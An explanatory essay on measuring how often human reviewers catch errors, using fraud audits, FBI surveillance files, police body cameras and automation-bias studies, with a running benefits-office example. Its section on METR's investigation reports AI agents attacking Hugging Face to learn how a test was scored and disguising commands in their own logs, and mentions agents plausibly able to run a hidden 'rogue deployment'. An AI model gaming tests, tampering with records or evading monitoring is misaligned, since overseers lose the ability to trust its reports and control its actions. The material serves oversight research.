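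The economists regard 0.33 as an upper bound, because the second assumption is surely too optimistic. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the catch rate in normal times would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. About a quarter of the clients even kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm and took them along. Other companies probably also received closer attention after Enron, which again makes normal scrutiny look better than it was.

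The 0.33 catch rate is no longer an upper bound if the first assumption is wrong. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, more of them would have been caught for that reason alone, and the true catch rate would be higher. Andersen audited Enron, so this is an obvious concern, and the study tests it in several ways. On eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies, including when the comparison was limited to Texas, where Enron was based. From 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, they were also caught about as often as other companies. That makes it less likely that they were worse companies to begin with. It also suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, these companies should have had fewer frauds left to find in the later period.

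Suspicion may also lead to accusations where there was no misconduct, and this objection is harder to rule out. A nervous new auditor may insist on restating accounts that another would have left alone, and lawyers may sue a company more readily if Andersen once audited it. Such cases would count as caught misconduct and lower the estimated catch rate. The finding that ordinary scrutiny missed a lot seems solid because all four measures support it, but the exact fraction is much less certain. Anastasia Zakolyukina used a statistical model of how chief executives manipulate accounts and estimated that only 6% of a broader range of misstatements were detected.

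None of these numbers carries over to AI review, where nobody is hiding the errors, but the method might. Suppose a newspaper exposed a string of wrongly stopped payments in one district, and the benefits office rechecked every decision there. If the recheck brought the errors found in that district to 16 per 1,000 proposals, while caseworkers elsewhere were finding the usual 5, ordinary review would be catching at most 31% of errors, provided the district was typical. But the district may have made the news because its decisions were unusually bad. An office that can choose which cases to recheck should pick them at random, which amounts to re-review.

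Jonathan Feinstein, another economist, developed a way to estimate missed violations from the ordinary differences between inspectors, without waiting for a scandal. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) sets out a model with two equations, one for the chance that a violation occurs and one for the chance that an inspector finds it if it does. Both equations are fitted together to the violations that inspectors recorded, and Feinstein applied the approach to tax returns and nuclear power plants. If the benefits office hands out cases at random, all its caseworkers receive the same mixture. So if one finds 8 real errors per 1,000 proposals and another finds 3, the second is catching at most three eighths of the errors, apart from chance. Feinstein's model also estimates what even the best caseworker misses, but that estimate depends on assuming a particular mathematical form for both equations,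 and it requires a factor that affects detection without affecting the errors themselves. If the office gives its hardest cases to its best caseworkers, they may find more errors because their cases contain more, and the model can easily attribute the difference to skill.

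## What the reviewer is allowed to see

Re-review suggests that the benefits office's caseworkers catch about 30% of the AI's errors. They may miss the rest because they overlook evidence, or because the evidence isn't on their screens. Suppose a claimant writes that her job ended in March, but the AI misses the letter and proposes to cut her benefit because of wages she no longer earns. The caseworker sees the old wages, the income rule and the proposed cut, which are all consistent. Studying the screen for longer wouldn't reveal the error, because the letter is in another folder.

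The visible share, *v* in the four-step formula, is the share of errors that a careful expert could find from what the reviewer sees.

If the AI that misread the letter also writes the summary on the caseworker's screen, the summary will probably repeat the mistake and seem to confirm the proposal. Material prepared by the party under review is the weakest kind of evidence because it tends to be wrong or incomplete in the same places as the work it supports, even when nobody is being dishonest.

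### Surveillance applications and the files behind them

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics called a rubber stamp because of its approval rate, reviews applications written by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and Justice Department lawyers, and relies on the government's declaration that the facts are sound. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods File" containing a document to support every factual statement in the application. A supervisor must review the file and sign a form confirming that the support is there.

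In *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020), the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, compared applications with these files. His staff visited eight FBI offices and selected 29 applications. The FBI couldn't find the files for four of them, and for three of those it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that the file contradicted or didn't clearly support. They averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

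Many of these were gaps in the paperwork rather than false statements. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the Inspector General's final report, the Justice Department eventually told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. For another 209 statements, the Woods File lacked support but the FBI later found it elsewhere. The Department judged four of the errors material, meaning they could have influenced the court, and concluded that none had undermined the court's decisions. The Department was assessing its own applications, and the Inspector General did not judge this independently.

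One of the four material errors was an omission that a judge couldn't have detected from the application, however sceptically they read it. The application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out FBI evidence indicating that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

The FBI supervisors had the files and still signed the forms. The auditors found little evidence in the files of how thoroughly the supervisors had checked them. So the judges had a low visible share, while the supervisors apparently had a high one but noticed too few of the errors they could see (a low *d*).

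The Inspector General also saw only part of the evidence. Of the 209 errors, 162 came from problems his staff had raised. The FBI found the other 47 when its lawyers rechecked all 29 applications against its wider records, including the four whose Woods Files were missing. His staff hadn't looked for relevant facts that an application left out, which would have required reading the whole case file. They also chose the 29 applications by judgment rather than at random, so the results don't give an error rate for surveillance applications in general.

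The FBI and the Justice Department had been doing their own accuracy reviews, but they told the field office in advance which application they would check and let it gather the supporting documents. Their reports on 42 applications from the same eight offices listed about 390 problems, roughly nine per application, compared with the Inspector General's 20 per application. Advance notice probably explains some of the gap. But the internal reviewers also accepted supporting documents from anywhere, while the Inspector General counted only what was in the Woods File, so we can't tell how much difference the notice made.

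### Body cameras and police complaints

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigates complaints about police officers. Before the police began wearing body cameras in large numbers in 2017, the board often had little evidence besides two conflicting accounts. In a 2020 report, it compared the outcomes of full investigations with and without video, including 318 in which it had body-camera footage.

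| Outcome of full investigations | Body-camera footage | Other video only | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board found misconduct | 31% | 29% | 13% |
| Board cleared the officer | 45% | 23% | 26% |
| Board reached a finding either way | 76% | 52% | 39% |

With footage, the board found more misconduct and also cleared more officers, which suggests that investigators could tell good complaints from bad ones more easily. If footage had only made the board more suspicious of officers, the board would have cleared fewer of them.

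This wasn't an experiment, though. Police precincts got cameras at different times, and cases with footage may have been easier to decide for other reasons. The 318 complaints were only about a quarter of the closed complaints with footage. Most of the rest ended early, usually because the complainant withdrew or couldn't be reached. The board's findings could also be wrong.

The results for rude language make it more likely that the footage itself mattered. The board upheld 19% of discourtesy allegations when it had no video, 36% with other video, which often lacks sound, and 56% with body-camera footage, which usually includes it. Later figures fit this pattern: an official testified in citymeetings.nyc's *Improvements in investigation quality and use of body-worn camera footage* (2025) that the share of complaints closed as "unable to determine" in 2024 was nearly 20 percentage points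 below the average before cameras. The testimony also credits better training for investigators, so cameras may not explain the whole drop.

Officers under investigation still partly control the body-camera footage, because they decide when to start and stop recording. In one case, an officer's partner told her to "turn it off, turn it off, turn it off!" shortly before police allegedly frisked a group of people. She did, and the board couldn't determine whether the stop was justified. Officers may also watch their footage before the board interviews them, and investigators noticed more of them describing the video instead of what they remembered, which adds little to the recording.

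### Who exposes corporate fraud

Company auditors can see far more than a surveillance judge can, since they can examine a client's accounts and question its staff, but they expose only a small share of the frauds that become public. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, journalists 13%, regulators of other industries 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

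These percentages aren't catch rates. If an employee goes public a month before the auditor would have found the fraud, the auditor gets no credit. Frauds that an auditor quietly stopped early aren't in the sample.

Access to inside information raised the probability that someone would be the one to detect a fraud by 15 percentage points, compared with relying on public information. But the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. They conclude that the difficulty of gathering information is a barrier only in smaller cases, because the rewards in big ones justify the effort. Alternatively, a few enormous cases may dominate the weighted figures and make them too imprecise to reveal an effect.

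The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. They could already see the accounts, so better access probably doesn't explain most of the increase. As with the FBI supervisors, it mattered whether people looked properly at what they could see.

Employees often know about a problem without having to search for it, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the named employees, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. An inspector who interviews caseworkers with their manager in the room should therefore expect to learn less than one who interviews them alone and protects their names.

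Access can also change how people work before any inspector arrives. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments did not allow it to inspect auditors in their countries. In a 2016 article, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits, so access may not explain the whole difference. The prospect of an inspection could likewise make the people who run an AI system check it more carefully.

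### What outside evaluators of AI can see

A reviewer who can only send questions to an AI system and read its answers can count the wrong answers if they know the right ones. They need other kinds of access to tell what else the system did along the way, or whether anyone at the company would have noticed the errors.

| What the evaluator can examine | What it can reveal | What it may still leave out |
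|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Wrong or harmful results | How the system arrived at them |
| Logs | Which files the AI opened and which commands it ran | Its apparent reasons, and anything the log didn't record |
| Reasoning records | Whether the AI seemed to know it was breaking a rule | Influences that the AI didn't write down |
| Internal documents | How the operator monitors the AI, and past incidents | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
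| Staff interviews | Workarounds and unwritten instructions | Things that staff are afraid to say |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had most of this access when it studied the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning they write while working), and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR then prepared a private report for each company. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

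METR organised its findings around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. Tests can show what a model is able to do, and its reasoning may reveal a motive. But opportunity depends on how closely the company watches its agents, which outside testing would not reveal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. An evaluator with access only to the public versions of the models would have had to guess at much of this.

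### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run with its raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They could also ask OpenAI's staff questions.

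This was enough to reconstruct the order of events and to estimate that about 700 agents took part. METR could also use the reasoning and messages to explain why the agents attacked. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face would have struggled to work that out from the attack alone.

But the agents had tampered with some of the records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had disguised at least one command as another, though only on a small scale. So an AI's log can also be material that the party under review prepared. A log is better evidence if a separate system records it and the AI can't change it.

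The datasets OpenAI assembled were incomplete at first. The researchers had planned to stay for two days, but they returned twice, first to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and again after METR had noted gaps in the data in its second draft. OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts. METR believes that this greatly strengthened its report, although a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more data, but METR could ask for it only because it had noticed the gaps.

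More access increased both what the reviewers could find and what they could overlook. Three people couldn't read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in the time they had, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable".

OpenAI also limited the scope of the review, excluding its own investigation, its planned fixes, earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems. The report is therefore good evidence of how the attack unfolded, but not of whether OpenAI's fixes will prevent another one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says future investigators should be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months.

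### Reasons for withholding information

Under the terms of the investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

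Developers have good reasons to limit what reviewers see. Competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, and a detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker get around it. Transcripts may also contain users' private conversations. New York's police gave similar reasons for redacting or withholding footage, such as that it showed children or people with sealed arrest records.

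These are mostly reasons to withhold information from the public, though, not from a trustworthy inspector. OpenAI let METR's team read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and restricted only what they could publish. Similarly, when an FBI agent can't put one of the bureau's most sensitive documents in the Woods File, someone at headquarters who is allowed to see it can verify the statement it supports.

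The disadvantage is that everyone else has to trust the inspector. One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. Such a law would at least prevent the company from choosing the questions, without requiring it to publish its trade secrets.

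### Measuring the visible share

The benefits office can measure its visible share by having experts review 100 known errors, once with only what appears on the caseworker's screen and once with the full record. The experts have as much time as they need, so that their speed doesn't affect the result.

The 500 errors that caseworkers caught last year would be a bad sample, since nearly all of them must have been visible to the caseworkers. If caseworkers catch 30% of errors, a sample of 100 should contain about 30 that they caught and 70 that they missed. Re-review has found only 12 missed errors so far. The office would do better to find the other 58 by re-reviewing more files than to take them from successful appeals, which would include hardly any overpayments.

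An expert who has read the full record can't forget it when she later sees the screen. The office should therefore split the experts into two groups. One group sees the screens for the first 50 errors and the full records for the other 50, and the other group does the reverse. The office should also mix in some cases without errors, and credit the experts only if they identify the actual error.

Suppose they find 60 of the errors from the screen and all 100 from the full record. Then

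***v* = 60 / 100 = 0.6**

With 100 errors, the 95% interval is about 0.50 to 0.69. If the experts had found only 90 of them from the full record, finding the other ten would probably have required information the office didn't have, so changing the screen wouldn't help reviewers catch those.

Since the catch rate is *v* × *d*, the office can now also estimate *d*:

***d* = 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.5**

Caseworkers notice about half of the errors they could see. This estimate is rough, because the uncertainty in the re-review's catch rate (20% to 43%) is enough by itself to put the true share anywhere from 33% to 72%. It is still useful for comparing possible improvements.

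| | *v* | *d* | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Caseworkers notice every visible error | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| Screen shows the full record, caseworkers equally attentive | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Screen shows the full record, caseworkers overwhelmed | 1 | 0.25 | 25% |

No training programme will get caseworkers to notice everything, so they can't reach a 60% catch rate with the present screen. Showing them the full record could raise the rate to 50%, but only if they still noticed half of the errors they could see. They might notice a smaller share with 400 proposals a day and much more to read. If *d* fell below 0.3, the office would catch fewer errors than it does now.

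It is probably better to add only the documents that matter most. The experts should note which document revealed each of the 40 hidden errors. If claimants' letters revealed 25 of them, putting the letters on the screen would raise *v* to 0.85 without overloading caseworkers with everything else. The screen should show the letters themselves, not the AI's summaries of them.

### Keeping track of an inspector's access

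An inspectorate or complaints board usually can't run this test because it doesn't have the full record for comparison. But it can track how many of its requests the operator grants, how long it waits for a response, and how much of its evidence the operator didn't choose. The CCRB's figures show how to do this and how the numbers can mislead.

From May 2017 to June 2019, New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) requested body-camera footage in 3,961 complaints and received it in 2,033, about half. In many of the others, the police replied that no footage existed rather than refusing to share it. But in 377 of the 2,033 complaints where the CCRB did receive footage (18.5%), the police had at some point said there was none. Some of these errors happened because the CCRB's requests were incomplete. Investigators often discovered the errors by luck, for example in an interview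 with an officer or, at least twice, from video given to the news media, so the true number may be higher. An inspector could test for such errors by occasionally requesting a document she already has.

Partial answers need their own count. In 43% of the complaints with footage, the police had redacted at least one video.

Average waits can understate delays because they leave out requests that are still open. The average wait for footage rose from 20 business days for requests made in late 2018 to 42 for those made in the second quarter of 2019, but 24% of the requests from that quarter were still open when the CCRB did its calculation. The share of requests closed within 20 business days doesn't have this problem. It was over 96% for most of 2018, then fell to 43% in the first quarter of 2019 and 1.7% in the second. The police blamed a backlog of over 1,000 public requests for footage,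 which they had to process after a court lifted a ban on releasing it.

The police and the CCRB signed an agreement in November 2019. According to a press release (CCRB 2020), the police would have to provide footage within 25 business days, or ten if it needed no redaction, and investigators would be able to search for it themselves at a secure facility. But Sourced, a news site, reports that the average response time reached 79 business days in the third quarter of 2020. The CCRB attributed the delays to police staff shortages during the pandemic and said that the backlog was later cleared. In November 2021 the agreement was still not fully in place, and OIG-NYPD, the city's inspector general for the police, argued that the CCRB needed direct access to the footage even with the agreement in place. An inspector should therefore measure the access she actually gets.

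The share of evidence obtained without the operator's selection is the most important of these figures, because an operator can answer every request promptly and still choose what to send. Before the agreement, police lawyers searched for all the body-camera footage themselves, so the CCRB's share for that footage was zero. Suppose an inspector at the benefits office examines 200 files, 150 that she drew at random from the database and 50 that the office supplied. Her share is 75%. If the office's files have a clearly lower error rate than hers, the office has probably been showing her its better work. But when only about 1% of approved decisions are wrong, she would need thousands of files to detect the difference.

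## How the AI's answer sways the reviewer

The benefits office's caseworkers notice only about half of the errors they could see. This may be partly because they read each file with the AI's proposal already in front of them. A caseworker who has just seen a proposal to cut a payment to €310 will probably read the file as background to that figure. She may overlook a payslip she would have used if she had worked out the amount herself.

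In that case she is no longer an independent check. She will tend to make mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong, which are the only ones where the office needs her.

### Automation bias and anchoring

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as an unjustified benefit cut. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. Anchoring is more general, because people's judgments stay too close to the first answer they see, whether it comes from an AI system or a colleague.

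Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much people's mistakes come to resemble the AI's. They recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer from each group of three. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, groups without the model's help were right 36.7% of the time. Groups that first saw three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time.

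Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the groups with help did better on the questions the model got right. But the share of questions that both the people and the model got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%.

Obedience to the model doesn't explain all of this, because the interface listed the three answers in random order and hid which one the model preferred. Even so, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one (11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another). The wrong answer probably seemed more plausible. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the conditions observationally, so the AI's help may not have caused the whole difference.

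### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, which Sánchez (2026) describes in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

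| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it overstates the harm done by bad advice. The middle column shows how radiologists performed with good advice rather than with none, so the gap also includes any improvement from the good advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

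In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI results swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time either way. Each figure is based on only 30 readings.

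Reviewers find it harder to resist the AI's error when it misses something, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look again. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

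In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading. A screening service can therefore find more cancers overall with AI while its readers get worse at catching the ones the AI misses, so that decline alone doesn't mean radiologists should stop using it.

### A heart-sound AI that kept getting worse

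Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI that was breaking down, whereas the radiologists faced one with scattered errors. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each recording.

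The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, this means they caught 58% of the AI's errors there, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

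Trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants got no feedback on whether an answer was right, so they could notice the decline in the AI's accuracy only by taking their own disagreements with it seriously. They seem to have doubted themselves instead. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in their first answers from block to block, although those answers did not become measurably less accurate.

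Schlicker and colleagues list several limits. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and the task was a single step of a diagnosis, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI also got worse quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. The researchers can't separate the effect of the wrong recommendations in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. But participants' first answers, given with the same mismatched pictures, stayed fairly accurate, which is some evidence that the AI's recommendations did most of the harm.

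In practice the task could easily be harder, because doctors are tired and busy, and a real AI's errors are usually rare, which makes people more likely to miss them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that people record their own view before they see an AI agent's recommendation, to prevent anchoring and to leave a record for later analysis.

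Schlicker and colleagues tested the idea by randomly assigning half of their participants to judge each sound before seeing the AI's answer, after which they could revise. In the last block, this group ended up 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly −2 to 27 points, so judging first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

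The participants who judged first gave better answers before they saw the AI's answer than after. Asking reviewers to judge first may therefore fail because they then give up their independent judgment. An operator could keep the reviewer's first answer instead of letting the reviewer overwrite it.

If doctors working alone are right about 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, their first answers would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). If the AI were always wrong, they would disagree with it in 80% of cases. A hospital that logged first answers would see this increase even if none of its doctors noticed a problem with the AI.

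The benefits office can't ask caseworkers to make 400 decisions a day without the AI's proposals, but it could hide the proposal in eight randomly chosen cases a day. That would give it about 2,000 independent judgments a year. When a caseworker's decision differs from the hidden proposal, a second person should settle the case without knowing which answer came from the AI.

### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

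Whether people defer to AI in particular or to any existing answer matters for how a review is designed. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, since some teachers received work that deserved 8 and others received work that deserved 2. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a human colleague or to an AI.

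When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that averaged 1.4 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% interval about 0.1 to 0.5 points). When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

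The researchers attribute the result mainly to teachers seeing the AI as a competent grader. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers in both versions rated the human grader more able than the AI. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, and they call this part of their evidence suggestive.

Teachers left 1.4 points of a three-point error in place even when it came from a colleague and the checklist showed it was wrong. Every group saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this was anchoring. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (2026) did include a group that saw no proposed figure. People estimating Olympic teams' chances of winning moved towards the figure they saw, whether it was deliberately too high or too low. They moved only slightly more when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Sánchez reports an experiment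 in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was said to come from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers seem to be swayed mostly by seeing an answer at all, so removing the AI's name from the screen would do little to reduce this influence. A second reviewer who can see the first reviewer's decision has much the same problem.

### Discriminatory recommendations

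Recent experiments show that a biased AI changes people's decisions, but they provide less evidence about whether people notice the bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), about 200 people chose traits for men and women, first alone and then with a simulated AI. They already favoured gender stereotypes when alone. With the AI, their choices shifted according to the pattern of bias the researchers built into it. If a reviewer and an AI share a stereotype, a discriminatory recommendation may look right to the reviewer.

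Explanations of the AI's answer may not help reviewers much. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss. But the study measured whether each diagnosis was right, and a clinician could get many right without realising that the AI treated one group of patients worse.

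People rarely discover such patterns by reviewing cases one at a time. Researchers found racial bias in a widely used American healthcare algorithm by analysing the records of 49,618 patients. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent.

On 120 questions about bias and fairness, people in the experiment by Shi and colleagues were over 30 percentage points more accurate with an AI's help than without it. A second AI might therefore help people spot unfairness, provided it doesn't share the bias of the AI under review.

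### Child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong answer comes from real work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm, such as the child's removal from home. If workers decide not to investigate one of the highest-risk cases, a supervisor must approve the decision.

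The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The finding doesn't show that the workers knew the score was wrong. A worker who went mainly by the phone call would disagree with wrong scores more often than with correct ones, even without suspecting a glitch. This hardly matters for the child, but it means the county couldn't have relied on its workers to report the fault. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have produced, so it isn't necessarily a wrong prediction. Most of the mistaken scores were close to the correct ones.

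One reason these workers were swayed less than the doctors who listened to heart sounds is that they had more information. The doctors had one recording and a picture of it. The workers had information from the call and could look up the family's records themselves, including the kind of data that the glitch had turned into zeros. In the four-step formula, the workers' visible share was high.

The hotline had also made these decisions for years without the tool, so many of its workers had presumably learned to judge calls themselves, whereas nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience. The county presented the score as one of several considerations, while the doctors received a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" from a system they had just heard was 96% accurate.

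The type of task may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where there is a fact to diagnose. When the task is to predict what people will do, researchers more often find the opposite, "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon a tool after seeing it make mistakes. These differences occurred together, so we can't tell which of them protected the children. Of these differences, access to the original records is the easiest for the benefits office to copy.

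### Measuring the AI's influence

An operator can measure how much the AI's answer sways its reviewers by comparing their catch rate on the same errors with the answer shown and with it hidden. When the answer is hidden, an error counts as caught if the reviewer reaches the right decision.

**loss on the AI's errors = catch rate with answer hidden − catch rate with answer shown**

For the ten breast-screening readers, the loss was 71 − 39 = 32 percentage points.

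The benefits office could run this test on the 60 known errors that experts found from the caseworker's screen, mixed with sound cases. As in the test of the visible share, two groups of caseworkers would swap conditions halfway through. The office must also hide anything else that reveals the AI's answer, such as its summary. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used the same radiologists for both conditions, with a six-week gap so they would forget the images. But the radiologists always read without the AI first, so any benefit from practice would have counted in the AI's favour. Swapping the order for half the readers avoids this.

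Suppose caseworkers catch 30 of the 60 visible errors with the proposal shown and 42 with it hidden. The loss is 20 percentage points. Since 60% of all errors are visible, removing the AI's influence completely would raise the office's catch rate from 30% to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Caseworkers missed the other 18 visible errors even with the proposal hidden, so the office would have to look for other causes, such as workload or a poor grasp of the rules. With only 60 errors, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 3 to 37 points, so it would be worth having several caseworkers judge each error.

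The sound cases are essential, because an AI can also sway reviewers towards flagging. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements after other AI models had looked for faults. With the models' findings hidden, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With the findings on screen, the majority marked it wrong in 58%. The findings may have helped reviewers see real faults or led them to accept false ones, and finding out which would require scenes with a known answer. Reviewers also agreed with one another more when they saw the findings, but this may be because they were following the same source, not because they were more reliable.

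Sound cases also show what the AI's answer adds. If π is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, then showing its answer changes the share of correct decisions by

**(1 − π) × gain on the cases it gets right − π × loss on the cases it gets wrong**

In the first comparison by Shi and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 34.7% of questions, the gain was 7.3 points and the loss was 16.1 points. The formula gives a change of −0.8 points, which matches the small drop in overall accuracy. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of questions, the same gain and loss would have raised accuracy by 6.1 points. So as an AI improves, showing its answer looks more beneficial, even if reviewers still miss the same share of its errors.

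### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests for whether oversight has succeeded. The first is whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is whether they do no worse than people alone. A team can pass either test while failing the other.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together | Better than the AI? | No worse than people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
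| Doctors diagnosing written cases with GPT-4 | 92% | 74% | 76% | No | Yes |
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | Above 58% | 58% | Yes | No |
| Online raters with Gemini | 63.4% | 62.5% | 64.5% | Yes | Yes |

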